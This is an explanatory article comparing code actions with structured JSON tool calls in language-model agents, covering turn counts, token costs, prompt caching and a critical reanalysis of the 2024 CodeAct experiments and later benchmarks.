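# Code actions versus structured tool calls in language-model agents

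## Two ways for a language model to act

A language model on its own produces text. To read a spreadsheet or send an email, it needs software that treats some of that text as instructions and carries them out. A *language-model agent* is a model that runs in a loop with such software. It chooses an action, receives the result, and then chooses another action or stops. Developers use two main formats for the action. In a *structured tool call*, the model writes the name of a function and its arguments in a fixed notation, usually JSON (a plain-text format for labelled data), and the software runs that function. In a *code action*, the model writes a short program, usually in Python, and a runtime executes it.

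Researchers and vendors have claimed since 2024 that agents acting in code complete more tasks in fewer steps than agents using structured tool calls. Acting in code can also shift decisions from the software team to the model, which can write loops, retries and filters into a program that exists for a single run. The team would otherwise write that logic once, test it and maintain it.

### The loop

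The *harness* is the fixed software around the model. It holds the list of *tools*, which are functions that can read or change something outside the model, and it alone runs them. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the documentation for the company's Claude models, describes the cycle. The harness sends the model the user's message and a description of each tool. The model responds with one or more tool calls. The harness runs them, attaches each output to its call, and sends back the original message, the model's response and the new results. The cycle repeats as long as the responses contain calls. It usually ends with a plain answer, but a length limit or a refusal can also end it, and the harness has to handle those cases too.

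The model chooses the tool, writes the arguments, and ends the task by making no more calls. The harness determines which tools exist, whether a call passes its checks, how much of a long result goes back to the model, and how many rounds the agent gets. The developer doesn't have to run all of the harness. For web search and code execution, Anthropic runs its own loop on its servers, with a cap on iterations, so a single request from the developer's application can set off several searches before a response comes back.

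One pass through the model, from prompt to completed output, is a *turn*, and the text that the model reads in a turn is its *context*. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, wrote the loop down in a form that still fits:

$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(a_t \mid c_t)$$

Here the $o$ terms are observations (first the user's message, later the results), the $a$ terms are actions, and the policy $\pi$ is the model. Unless the harness trims it, the context $c_t$ only grows. An expense report returned at step 3 is still there at step 20, and the model processes it again at every step in between. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, tool descriptions also count against the model's context limit, and OpenAI bills them as input.

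Both formats fit this scheme but differ in how much a single action $a_t$ can do and how much of what happened comes back as $o_{t+1}$.

### One task in both formats

Suppose a manager asks an agent which of the 20 people in an engineering department exceeded their travel budget in the third quarter. The task is adapted from one in Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025). The agent has three tools. `list_employees` returns everyone in a department, with each person's ID and seniority level, `travel_expenses` returns one person's expense lines for a quarter, and `travel_limit` returns the budget for a level.

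With structured calls, the model first asks for the list of employees. Then it takes them one by one:

```json
{"name": "travel_expenses",
 "arguments": {"employee_id": "E07", "quarter": "Q3"}}
```

The harness parses this, runs the function and returns the result:

```json
[{"date": "2026-07-14", "item": "flight", "amount": 640.00},
 {"date": "2026-07-16", "item": "hotel",  "amount": 415.50},
 {"date": "2026-07-16", "item": "dinner", "amount": 38.20},
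 ...]
```

In Anthropic's version, each person has 50 to 100 expense lines, all of which enter the model's context. The model adds up each person's expenses in text and compares the total with the limit for that person's level. If the department has three seniority levels, the job takes 24 calls: one for the list of employees, 20 for expenses and three for limits. At one call per turn, the model answers on turn 25.

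With a code action, the model writes this instead:

```python
limits = {}
for person in list_employees("engineering"):
    level = person["level"]
    if level not in limits:
        limits[level] = travel_limit(level)
    lines = travel_expenses(person["id"], "Q3")
    spent = sum(line["amount"] for line in lines)
    if spent > limits[level]:
        print(person["name"], spent, limits[level])
```

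The runtime executes it and returns whatever it printed:

```
Ines Okoro 11840.0 10000
Tom Reyes 6310.5 6000
```

Only those two lines, and none of the expense lines, enter the model's context. The runtime does the addition with ordinary arithmetic, and the model answers the manager on turn 2.

The program's disadvantage is that the model commits to it before seeing any data. The expression `line["amount"]` works only if the records have a field of that name, whereas a model that makes structured calls can read whatever comes back and adjust. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* therefore advises developers to declare the shape of each tool's output, and to leave a tool out of programs if nobody knows the shape in advance. Correct field names don't remove every risk. If a hotel bill in yen appears among the euro amounts, a model that reads the lines can see the different currency, but the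 program above adds the bill to the total as if it were in euros.

### Designs in between

Most current systems fall between the two. The smallest change from one call per turn is to allow several. OpenAI's models have done this since the releases of 6 November 2023, according to OpenAI's *Assistants Function Calling*, and Anthropic's *Parallel tool use* lets the application run such calls at the same time or in sequence. On the travel task, this removes most of the difference in the number of turns. The model requests the list on turn 1, requests all 20 expense reports and all three limits on turn 2, and answers on turn 3. It still receives every expense line and has to do the sums itself. No call in a batch can use the result of another, because the model writes all the arguments before any call runs. For models that still make calls one at a time, Anthropic's *Encouraging parallel tool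 calls with a batch tool* (2025) describes adding a tool that wraps several calls to the other tools in a single call, which the developer's code then unpacks.

A second hybrid puts the program inside a structured call. The developer adds a tool whose argument is source code, and the harness passes that argument to an interpreter. In Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling*, the Python is a string in a JSON call to a tool named `code_execution`. The company's tool for shell commands works the same way. OpenAI also lets developers define custom tools that take free text, so a program can arrive without the JSON wrapping. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), which introduced structured calls to its models, already included an example function whose only argument was a SQL query. If a runtime executes the contents of a call as a program, the action is a code action, whether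 or not the call uses JSON.

*Programmatic tool calling*, which some vendors call code mode, limits what the program can access. The deployer fixes a *tool catalogue*, the list of tools with their descriptions, and the system generates a *stub* for each tool, a function signature through which the program can call it. In Anthropic's implementation, a program pauses when it calls `travel_expenses`. The developer's application receives an ordinary JSON call with an extra field that identifies the program that made it. The application runs the tool and returns the result, then the program resumes. The model sees only the program's final output. If no result arrives within about four minutes, the call raises a timeout error that the program can catch. The application still receives 24 JSON calls from the travel program, although the model did not write them one at a time.

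A general interpreter or a shell, the command line through which people operate a computer, is at the far end of the range. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced CodeAct, the best-known version that uses an interpreter. A CodeAct agent writes every action as Python code and receives the output or error message as its next observation. The agent can import any installed package, and a shell can do almost anything the machine can, so deployers run either the interpreter or the shell in a *sandbox*, a restricted environment that limits what the executed code can reach.

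These designs also differ in what survives from one action to the next. In a persistent interpreter, variables, imports and function definitions from one program remain available to the next. If the travel program had stored its expense lines in a variable, the model could answer the manager's next question (how much of that went on flights?) with one new line of code and no new calls. When a program fails on its last line, the model can repair that line and keep the data it has already fetched. The drawback is that the next result may depend on interpreter state that isn't in the context. The model can inspect that state only by printing it, and a program that relies on a variable from six turns ago fails if the runtime has restarted since.

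OpenAI starts each program in a fresh JavaScript runtime and keeps no JavaScript state between programs. Anthropic runs Python in a container that a developer can reuse to keep state, though its documentation doesn't specify whether that state includes variables in memory or only files.

### Where the two formats came from

The two formats developed side by side. In 2022, ReAct had a model alternate written reasoning with short text commands (`search`, `lookup` and `finish`) to a small Wikipedia interface. Around the same time, Chen and colleagues, in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, and Gao and colleagues, in *PAL*, had models express their reasoning as runnable programs. Other groups had models write code to control robots or game characters. According to Wang and colleagues, those agents relied on ready-made control functions and hand-built prompts, and struggled to adjust to the results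 of their actions. Native function calling arrived in June 2023, when OpenAI released versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 fine-tuned to recognise when a request needed a function and to produce JSON that fitted its signature. CodeAct followed in 2024 with its claim of higher success in fewer turns. At the end of that year, Hugging Face released *smolagents*, an open-source library that offers both an agent that acts in code and one that makes JSON calls. Anthropic released programmatic tool calling as a beta feature in November 2025, and OpenAI had its own version by 2026.

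### A new format or new powers

The phrase "code agent" covers two changes that can occur separately. One is a new *format* for calling the same tools. The travel program above has only the same three functions, so 24 JSON calls could do everything it does. The other is giving the agent new *abilities*. With a shell, the same agent might find last quarter's finance spreadsheet on a shared drive, open it with a data-analysis package and never use the three tools. If that agent scores higher, the reason may be its access to the spreadsheet rather than the code format.

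The original case for CodeAct mixes arguments about format with an argument about powers. Wang and colleagues argue that models have seen a great deal of code in training, and that code supports loops, conditions and variables. Both points concern format, since they would hold even for a program that could call only three travel functions. Wang and colleagues also argue that an agent acting in code can use existing Python packages, whereas a JSON agent needs someone to build each tool by hand. A developer could narrow this difference in powers by adding tools to the catalogue, without changing the format.

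It is hard to tell from a product's name what it lets a model do. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell a feature called programmatic tool calling. OpenAI's runtime has no package installation, direct network access or general filesystem, and its programs reach the outside world only through the tools that the developer has enabled. But a developer may enable a shell as one of those tools, and then the fixed catalogue restricts very little. Anthropic runs its programs in the same containers as its general code-execution tool, and Anthropic's *Code execution tool* records an upgrade that gave that tool shell commands and direct file manipulation without changing its name.

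Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Is Bash All You Need?*, pulled the two changes apart more carefully than most. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, gave agents five interfaces to the same workplace tasks and held the model, the task text, the base prompt and the stopping rules constant. (Bash is a widely used shell.)

| Interface | What the model writes | What an action can reach |
|---|---|---|
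| Tool-only | Structured calls | The catalogue |
| Programmatic tool calling | Python programs | The same catalogue |
| Bash | Shell commands | Whatever the sandbox allows |
| Bash+Tool | Either shell commands or structured calls | The sandbox and the catalogue |
| Bash+Synthesis | Shell commands | The sandbox, plus scripts the agent saved during earlier tasks |

The first two rows differ only in format, and Mak and colleagues found broadly similar scores for them. The shell, in the third row, scored higher than both. The second and third rows differ mainly in the agent's powers, although the third also replaces Python functions with shell commands. The first and third rows differ in both format and powers, so comparing them doesn't show which difference caused the shell's higher score.

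## Why code should need fewer steps, and when it should not

On the travel task, structured calls made one at a time took 25 turns and the program took two, although both used the same three functions. The gap comes from what each format lets the model put into a single action, not from how good the model is, so anyone can work it out on paper before running an experiment.

### What fits into one action

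A model that writes a structured call has to spell out every argument, so when one tool's output is the next tool's input, the model has to read that output and write it out again. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* describes an agent that downloads a meeting transcript from Google Drive and attaches it to a customer's record in Salesforce. (MCP is the Model Context Protocol, a standard for describing tools to agents and invoking them.) The transcript passes through the model twice, which could add 50,000 *tokens* (pieces of text, each about three-quarters of an English word) for a two-hour meeting. The second pass costs more because the model is writing the transcript, and Anthropic's *Pricing* lists output at five times the price of input for its current models. Copying a long text also gives the model more chances to make a mistake. In a program, a variable carries the transcript from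 one function to the other, so the model writes only the variable's name.

Loops and conditions also reduce the number of turns. With a loop, an agent can apply the same steps to every item in a list in one action, whereas Wang and colleagues point out that a JSON agent has to act once per item. They note that a developer could imitate an if-statement with special tools, but only with careful engineering.

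Parallel calls cover the simplest loops, in which no call needs another's result, but they handle early stopping badly. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that needs one healthy server out of three. With one call per turn, the agent can stop at the first healthy server, but each check takes a turn. With parallel calls, it takes a single turn but always checks all three. A program can check them in order within one turn and stop when it finds a healthy one. Code also saves turns when an agent has to wait. A program can check a Slack channel every few seconds until a notification appears, while an agent without code has to alternate between checking and sleeping, at one turn each.

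Let $N$ be the number of calls a task needs and $D$ the length of the longest chain in which each call needs the result of the one before. Making one call per turn takes $N + 1$ turns, including the final answer, while making calls in parallel takes $D + 1$. The travel task has 24 calls but a longest chain of only two (the list of employees, then everything else), so it takes 25 turns with one call per turn and three with parallel calls. A program takes two turns however long the chain is, provided that code can derive each later argument from the earlier results. It therefore saves $D - 1$ turns over parallel calls, which is only one turn on the travel task.

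Programs also let the model choose which parts of a tool's result it sees. In another of Anthropic's examples, a program fetches a spreadsheet of 10,000 rows, filters them, and prints five. With parallel calls, the model receives every result whole unless the harness truncates it or the tool's author provided a filter.

### Counting what the model reads

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *ProgAgent*, put the difference into a formula. In the notation used earlier for the agent loop, with bars for length in tokens, the context of an agent that makes structured calls has this length at turn $T$:

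$$|c_T| = |c_1| + \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\bigl(|a_t| + |o_{t+1}|\bigr)$$

The harness appends every call $a_t$ and every result $o_{t+1}$ in full. For an agent that writes programs, the sum runs over each program $\rho_t$ and whatever it printed, $r_t$:

$$|c_T| = |c_1| + \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\bigl(|\rho_t| + |r_t|\bigr)$$

With code actions, tool results stay in the runtime's variables, so their size doesn't affect the length of the context unless the program prints them.

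Both formulas give the length of the context at one moment. The model reads that context again on every turn, so the total it reads over a task is the sum of all the lengths. With a prompt of $P$ tokens, and $d$ tokens for each call together with its result, $N$ calls at one per turn add up to

$$(N+1)\,P + d\,\frac{N(N+1)}{2}$$

The context grows in proportion to the number of sequential calls, while the total amount of text the model reads across those calls grows quadratically. Red Hat's *Code execution with MCP* (2026) loosely describes the context itself as growing quadratically.

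Suppose, using invented numbers, that the prompt takes 3,000 tokens and already contains the employee list and the travel limits, so only the expense calls remain. Each call and its result take 1,500 tokens. With one call per turn, the model reads 3,000 tokens on the first turn, 4,500 on the second and 33,000 on the last. With parallel calls, it reads 3,000 on the first turn and 33,000 on the second. The program needs a longer prompt, say 4,500 tokens, to hold the stubs and the instructions for using them. The script and its output add 500, so the model reads 4,500 tokens on the first turn and 5,000 on the second.

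| How the agent acts | Turns for 20 people | Input tokens for 20 people | Input tokens for 40 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call per turn | 21 | 378,000 | 1,353,000 |
| All calls in parallel | 2 | 36,000 | 66,000 |
| One program | 2 | 9,500 | 9,500 |

Going from the first row to the second saves 342,000 tokens for 20 people, all of it from fewer turns. Going from the second row to the third saves another 26,500 by keeping results out of the context. The size of each saving depends on which change comes first. Suppose a developer first rewrote `travel_expenses` to return one total per person, so that a call with its result took 100 tokens. An agent still making one call per turn would then read 84,000 tokens, a saving of 294,000 with no fewer turns. The two savings overlap because the total is roughly the number of turns multiplied by the length of the context.

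Parallel calls and a better `travel_expenses` are both possible without code actions, but code lets the model make such changes itself for a question that the tool's author did not anticipate.

A shorter context may also help the model answer correctly. Li and colleagues tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on tasks in four sizes, with the same instructions and tools in each but a database that grew from 99 to 711 kilobytes. With structured calls, the share of tasks that the model solved at least once in eight tries fell from 95% at the smallest size to 42% at the largest, while with programs it stayed above 90%. However, the comparison favours programs, because Li and colleagues designed the tasks around loops and combinations of tables, and kept only those that the same model had solved with a program at least once in eight tries at every size. Growing data can hurt structured calls badly, but a deployer's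 own tasks may be quite different from these.

### What caching does to the bill

Model providers charge less for text that a model has recently processed, through *prompt caching*. An agent's context suits this well, since each turn repeats the previous one and adds to the end. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for five minutes, and a tenth of the normal price to read it back. Reading back costs a twentieth on its Claude Opus 5.5 model and a fortieth on Claude Fable 5.1. If the harness stores every new token once and nothing expires, the invented numbers for 20 people turn into these bills, expressed in full-price input tokens:

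| How the agent acts | No caching | Reads at one-tenth | Reads at one-fortieth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call per turn | 378,000 | 75,750 | 49,875 |
| All calls in parallel | 36,000 | 41,550 | 41,325 |
| One program | 9,500 | 6,700 | 6,363 |

The program's advantage over one call per turn shrinks from about 40-fold to 11-fold, and then to 8-fold. The source of the saving also changes. At one-tenth, taking fewer turns and keeping results out of the context each save about 34,000 to 35,000 tokens. At one-fortieth, taking fewer turns saves only 8,550, and keeping results out of the context accounts for four-fifths of the total saving. Cheap rereading removes most of the penalty for taking many turns, but every expense line that enters the context is still billed at least once.

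Caching also reduces the fixed cost of a long prompt. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, the cached text starts with the tool definitions, then the system instructions and the messages, so stubs placed at the front cost full price once and little after that. The sandbox adds little to the bill. Anthropic charges nothing for the first 1,550 hours of code execution a month and five cents an hour after that, with a five-minute minimum, so a short program costs less than half a cent.

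Each extra turn still adds time because the model has to produce another response. Anthropic says this takes hundreds of milliseconds to seconds, and a discount on input does not remove that wait.

### Where the turns come back

A program can only make decisions that its author could write down in advance. Suppose the manager also wants to know whether the two people who overspent had a good reason. The program can find them and print the notes on their expense claims, but the model has to read the notes. If one note refers to an email thread, the model writes a second program to fetch the thread and reads it before answering. The task now takes three turns, and better code won't reduce that number.

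If a task contains $J$ points at which the model must read a result before it can continue or answer, it takes at least $J + 1$ turns. Judgements that don't depend on each other can share a turn, so reading twenty notes printed together counts as one point. A program can also avoid this minimum by calling another model as a tool. Li and colleagues cite a design called recursive language models, in which code passes selected snippets of a long text to further model calls. This moves the judgements out of the agent's own turns, but the extra model calls still cost money.

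When a model must read each result before choosing its next action, its program amounts to a single structured call written in Python. Li and colleagues observed this in browser control, where the next click may depend on what the current page shows. They found that 40.7% of the code actions from their larger trained model made a single tool call, used no loop, condition or error handling, and did not select what to print.

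The vendors' advice is consistent with this distinction, even where it appears to conflict. Anthropic recommended programs in 2025 for workflows with three or more dependent calls, but its current documentation advises against them for strictly sequential work. The difference is in how the calls depend on each other. Code can pass an ID from one call to the next, but the program has to stop if the model must judge the first result before the second call. OpenAI recommends direct calls for adaptive search, since each result should influence the model's next decision, whereas Anthropic lists search among the best uses of programs. Both positions are reasonable, because code can discard most of a long page, but the model has to decide what to look for next.

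A program saves no turns on a task with a single call, but it still uses tokens for the stubs. With the invented numbers and no caching, one structured call uses 7,500 input tokens over two turns, while the program uses 9,500. The program uses fewer tokens once there are three parallel calls. The size of the results matters as much as the number of calls. If each call with its result took only 100 tokens, the two methods would use the same number of tokens only at 35 parallel calls. Anthropic ran an internal evaluation on τ²-bench, a set of airline, retail and telecom tasks in which the agent makes one or two calls in sequence at a time. Programmatic tool calling left the scores unchanged and raised the cost by about 8%.

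Structured calls can also have the larger fixed overhead. Red Hat connected an agent to 38 tools, whose descriptions took about 15,000 tokens on every turn, and then replaced them with a single tool for running Python. The agent looked up the other tools from inside its programs. On the one task that Red Hat reports, the largest context fell from 49,697 tokens to 36,518. But the agent took more turns with code (25 against 21) and made more calls (15 against 10), partly because it had to look tools up and retry failed calls. The whole saving was present on the first turn, before any tool had run. It then shrank slightly, because the context grew by 9,883 tokens with code and by 8,492 without it. The saving therefore came from leaving out tool descriptions, and Anthropic sells a search feature that does this for structured calls as well. One task can't show what usually happens, but it does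 show that using code doesn't always reduce the number of turns.

The model writes its program before it sees any data, so checking the data first takes an extra turn. Li and colleagues prompt the model to print and inspect the first result before it processes many. Doing this properly takes one program to inspect the result and a second to run the loop. The travel task then takes three turns, the same as with parallel structured calls. The example in their prompt avoids the extra turn by putting both steps in one program, but the model then sees the result's type only after the loop has run.

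A program can also treat an error message as data. MCP provides a field that marks a result as an error, but some servers leave it out, so the program receives the error text as if the call had succeeded. A model that reads "query timeout" in a structured result can recognize the failure, but a program that counts results may count the message as one of them. Li and colleagues' system turns marked errors into exceptions, which stop a program unless it handles them. When they switched this feature off, their larger model's pass rate on a benchmark of long tasks fell from 38.3% to 34.5%.

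### The argument from familiarity

A separate argument for code is that models can write each action better in it, regardless of how many steps a task takes. Models learn from a great deal of code in *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, which uses existing text. In *Code Mode*, a post for the internet company Cloudflare, Varda and Pai argue that a model has seen real code from millions of open-source projects but can learn to make tool calls only from synthetic examples, because the special tokens that mark those calls never occur in ordinary text. They report that agents handled more tools, and more complex ones, when the tools appeared as a library in TypeScript (a version of JavaScript with declared data types). They offer familiarity as a possible reason and give no measurements.

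Developers can make more examples of tool calls for models to train on. Varda and Pai acknowledge that developers train models specially to call tools, and OpenAI was already fine-tuning models for function calling in 2023. Wang and colleagues found that JSON did poorly with open models but decently with closed commercial ones, and suggested that the closed models might have had targeted training on JSON. If so, code's head start from pretraining shrinks as that training improves, and a result from one generation of models may not carry over to the next.

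A model's familiarity with code also doesn't extend to the particular functions it is given. It has seen many Python loops but never `travel_expenses`, so in either format it must learn that function's arguments and results from the prompt. Familiarity with Python can even lead to mistakes. In Red Hat's tests, Google's Gemini Flash wrote `list_events` for a tool called `list-events`, which may well be because Python doesn't allow hyphens in names.

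Some direct evidence counts against the argument, at least for small models. Li and colleagues tested two versions of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, on MCP-Atlas, a benchmark that uses real MCP servers. Before further training, the 8-billion-parameter version passed 7.6% of tasks with structured calls and 3.6% with programs, and the 14-billion-parameter version passed 12.4% and 3.8%. Any code they had seen in pretraining didn't make them better at acting in code than at making structured calls, but they did score higher with programs after Li and colleagues trained them to act in code. We can infer little from such low scores about the strongest current models, which write far better programs and have had far more practice at calling tools.

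## The CodeAct experiments of 2024

If code helps because models are familiar with it, a model should write even a single call better in Python than in JSON. If code helps because it has loops and variables, it should help most on tasks that need several tools. Wang and colleagues tested each prediction in its own experiment, on 17 models from 2023 or earlier. Eight were open models, such as Meta's Llama 2, and nine were closed commercial models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4.

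On each turn, an agent in the CodeAct framework either writes to the user in plain language or sends Python code to an interpreter. Most earlier systems that wrote code to solve a task had one attempt, so if the program failed, the task failed. Voyager, a Minecraft agent, did revise its programs, but it wrote each skill as a complete function and had to run the whole function before it could change anything. A CodeAct agent can run one line and look at the output before deciding on the next. It uses the same loop as an agent that makes structured calls, so researchers can change the action format without changing the loop.

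### Single calls

The first experiment reuses *API-Bank*, a benchmark by Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023). It has 73 working tools, including a weather forecast and an image generator, and 314 dialogues in which human annotators recorded the right calls. Wang and colleagues took the easiest level, where the prompt already describes the tools, and asked for exactly one call at a time. For the travel tool from the earlier example, the three formats would look like this:

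```
Python:  travel_expenses(employee_id="E07", quarter="Q3")
JSON:    {"action": "travel_expenses", "employee_id": "E07", "quarter": "Q3"}
Text:    Action: travel_expenses, employee_id: E07, quarter: Q3
```

Each answer is a single call, so loops and variables give Python no advantage, and any difference should come from how well the model handles the notation. The harness runs the model's call and marks it correct if its output matches that of the annotators' call, regardless of how the model wrote it. A missing bracket and a wrong choice of tool count equally as failures.

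Averaging the published scores within each group of models gives this:

| Correct single calls | Python | JSON | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight open models | 26% | 14% | 26% |
| Nine closed models | 74% | 72% | 71% |

Python beat JSON on every open model, by a wide margin on some. Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters got 38.1% of calls right in Python and 8.5% in JSON. But plain text did as well as Python, and each came first on four of the eight models. Wang and colleagues attribute the open models' ability with Python to the large amount of code in their pretraining. If familiarity with code were the main cause, Python should have beaten text too, because millions of software projects use Python and nothing comparable exists for the text format, a comma-separated line that begins with "Action:". The results fit better with the idea that these models had a particular problem with JSON.

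Among the closed models, Claude 2 did much better in Python (76.7% against 59.4% in JSON), while both versions of GPT-4 did better in JSON, by six to seven percentage points. The GPT-4 results are consistent with Wang and colleagues' suggestion that some vendors had trained their models on JSON. They also mean that if a GPT-4 agent does better with code on the longer tasks in the second experiment, it probably isn't because it writes each call better.

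### Whole tasks

For the second experiment, Wang and colleagues built their own benchmark, M3ToolEval, because they had found no existing one that required combining several tools and allowed all three formats. M3ToolEval has 82 tasks, written by hand, in web browsing, finance, travel planning, science and information processing, and each domain has its own tools. In one task, the agent has to find the current price of an item in an online shop. It can click links, scroll, go back a page and use a calculator.

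On each turn, the model either acts or proposes an answer, which must match the correct one exactly. After a wrong answer, the harness prompts the model to try again. The run ends at a correct answer or after ten turns. The prompt contains no worked examples. With code, the model may write any Python, including loops and conditionals, while the instructions for JSON and text allow only one tool at a time.

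These are the results for the closed models:

| Model | Code: success | Code: turns | JSON: success | JSON: turns | Text: success | Text: turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-1106-preview | 74.4% | 5.5 | 52.4% | 7.6 | 53.7% | 7.7 |
| gpt-4-0613 | 67.1% | 6.6 | 56.1% | 7.6 | 45.1% | 8.0 |
| claude-2 | 54.9% | 7.2 | 39.0% | 8.3 | 29.3% | 8.5 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 | 51.2% | 7.0 | 26.8% | 8.8 | 20.7% | 9.2 |
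| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | 29.3% | 8.4 | 15.9% | 9.0 | 14.6% | 9.0 |
| gemini-pro | 22.0% | 8.8 | 19.5% | 9.1 | 11.0% | 9.5 |
| claude-instant-1 | 20.7% | 8.8 | 31.7% | 8.6 | 24.4% | 8.9 |
| text-davinci-003 | 20.7% | 9.2 | 18.3% | 9.0 | 7.3% | 9.6 |
| text-davinci-002 | 4.9% | 9.7 | 4.9% | 9.8 | 8.5% | 9.6 |

The first row is the study's best evidence that loops and variables help. That model did six points better with JSON on single calls, but 22 points better with Python code on whole tasks. Claude Instant showed the opposite pattern. It did ten points better with code on single calls, but solved 17 of the 82 whole tasks with code and 26 with JSON. That nine-task loss is as large as the older GPT-4's gain from using code.

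No open model solved more than 13 tasks in any format. The best, Lemur, solved 13 with JSON and 11 with code, and Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model solved three with JSON and none with code. Wang and colleagues suggest that the open models were weak at solving tasks and at following complex instructions without examples. They then trained their own open models, called CodeActAgent, to act in code.

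### Where the 20% and the 30% come from

Both of the study's famous figures describe its strongest model, gpt-4-1106-preview. The model solved 74.4% of tasks with code and 53.7% with text, its second-best format, a difference of 20.7 percentage points. Wang and colleagues call this an absolute improvement of up to 20% in the body of the paper, but in the abstract and their code repository they write only "up to 20% higher success rate". A reader could easily take that as a relative increase, from 53.7% to about 64%. The relative increase was actually 39%, from 44 tasks to 61.

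The results include a gain larger than 20 points. The June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 had a success rate 24.4 percentage points higher with code than with JSON, its second-best format.

The claim of up to 30% fewer actions matches the same model's turns, since 5.5 is 28.6% less than 7.7 and 27.6% less than 7.6. No other model comes as close to 30%. The figure measures turns rather than tool calls, and a turn can also be a proposed answer. One turn of Python can contain many calls, so 30% fewer turns doesn't mean 30% fewer tool calls. Hugging Face later repeated the figure in support of smolagents.

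### Averages over all the models

"Up to" figures describe the best case, so it helps to work out the averages as well. They give equal weight to every model:

| Average | Success: code | JSON | Text | Turns: code | JSON | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 17 models | 22% | 17% | 14% | 8.7 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Eight open models | 5% | 4% | 3% | 9.5 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| Nine closed models | 38% | 29% | 24% | 7.9 | 8.6 | 8.9 |

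On average, then, code actions raise the success rate over JSON by about five percentage points and save about half a turn, or 5%. The weak models lower both average gains. A model that fails nearly every task uses nearly all its ten turns in either format, so its turn count would barely change even if code suited it better. Weak models can also fail in ways that reveal little about action formats. In one published transcript, a small model based on Llama 2 had to find a price and answered 12.34, the example number in the formatting instructions. When the harness rejected this, the model guessed 123.45 and then 1234.56, without calling any tools.

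The gain is also unevenly spread. Across all 17 models, agents solved 70 more tasks with code than with JSON. Five models (the two versions of GPT-4, the two of GPT-3.5, and Claude 2) together solved 71 more, and the other twelve together solved one fewer. In this study, code helped some capable models a great deal and had little effect or a harmful one on most of the others, so the average gain of five points does not describe a typical model.

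Wang and colleagues also report that code had the highest success rate on 12 of the 17 models and took the fewest turns on 12. The first count includes two models on which all three formats tied, one of them at zero. The second includes two Llama 2 models that solved no tasks with code.

Average turns have a further problem: they partly measure success. If $s$ is the share of tasks solved, $t$ the average number of turns on those tasks, and every failed run lasts ten turns, then the average over all tasks is

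$$\bar{T} = s\,t + 10\,(1 - s)$$

An agent that solves more tasks gets a lower average turn count even if it works no faster. For gpt-4-1106-preview, the formula gives about 4.0 turns per solved task with code and 5.4 with JSON. If the JSON agent had solved as many tasks as the code agent, still at 5.4 turns each, its average would have dropped from 7.6 turns to 6.6. About half of the 2.1-turn gap therefore comes from the code agent's higher success rate and is not separate evidence that it works faster.

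The correction reverses the comparison for Claude Instant. Its average over all tasks was slightly worse with code (8.8 turns against 8.6 with JSON), but on the tasks it solved, it needed about 4.2 turns with code and 5.6 with JSON. The tasks it solved with code may have been easier. These estimates are rough because some failed runs must have ended before the tenth turn. The smallest Llama 2 model solved nothing with code but averaged only 8.9 turns, perhaps because some runs exceeded its context window.

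### How fair was the comparison?

The turn limit can make a slower agent fail a task it might otherwise finish. With one call per turn and one turn for the answer, a JSON agent can make at most nine calls. The travel task from earlier needs 24, so no model could solve it with JSON under these rules, while a program could solve it in two turns. The published averages don't show how many of the 82 tasks came near the limit. Repeating the experiment with 30 turns would show how much of the success gap remains when the JSON agent has time to finish.

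The study's limit of one structured call per turn was already restrictive when it appeared. OpenAI had introduced multiple calls per turn in its releases of 6 November 2023, the date that "1106" refers to in gpt-4-1106-preview. The experiment therefore compares code with the slowest form of structured calling, and part of code's advantage may come from batching, which JSON can also provide.

Wang and colleagues asked for JSON in an ordinary prompt, between the markers "Action:" and "End Action", instead of using the native function calling that OpenAI already offered, so the format was not one that commercial models had learned. The example in that prompt lists arguments without their names, and the tool descriptions use Python signatures whichever format the agent must write, so a JSON agent has to translate them. These choices favour code slightly. They probably don't explain GPT-4's result,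 since GPT-4 also wrote its JSON from a prompt in the first experiment and did better with it than with Python. The limit of one call per turn looks like a more serious handicap for that model.

Code also gave the agent new capabilities, so the two agents differed in more than notation. A Python agent can sort a list, compare dates or add up a column using the language's built-in features. A JSON agent has only the tools the benchmark's designers provided, and in the web-browsing tasks each calculation takes a turn with the calculator. The comparison is still closer than one between JSON and a full shell, because both agents need the tools to get the data on which the answers depend.

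The benchmark is also small. If its 82 tasks count as independent draws, a 95% confidence interval for the 22-point gap between code and JSON on gpt-4-1106-preview runs from about 8 to 36 points. The effect is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The intervals for the older GPT-4's 11-point gain and Claude Instant's 11-point loss both include zero. Each agent attempted the same tasks in every format, so a task-by-task comparison could narrow these ranges. But the tasks come from only five domains with shared tools, which makes them less independent than the calculation assumes. Adding more models doesn't solve this, since all 17 worked on the same 82 tasks.

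The researchers who proposed the method also designed the test around combinations of tools, where they expected code to help. That is a sensible way to check whether the mechanism works, but it can't show how often real work requires such combinations. A deployer whose agent mostly makes one or two calls per request should expect a much smaller benefit. In *CodeNav*, Gupta, Weihs and Kembhavi (2024) reused both benchmarks for an agent that searches a codebase for the functions it needs, and judged such tests not complex enough to show the advantages of that approach.

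Wang and colleagues observed that the gains from code grow as models become more capable, but the evidence for a general trend is thin. If the trend did hold, today's models should benefit more than GPT-4 did. Weak models score near zero in every format, so some widening of the gap is inevitable as scores rise. Among the stronger models, the pattern is irregular. The June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 gained 24 points over JSON, while the more capable GPT-4 of the same month gained 11. The gain doubled between GPT-4's two versions, but a third of the increase came from a fall in the JSON score. The trend must also reverse at some point, because a model that solves nearly every task with JSON has little left to gain from code.

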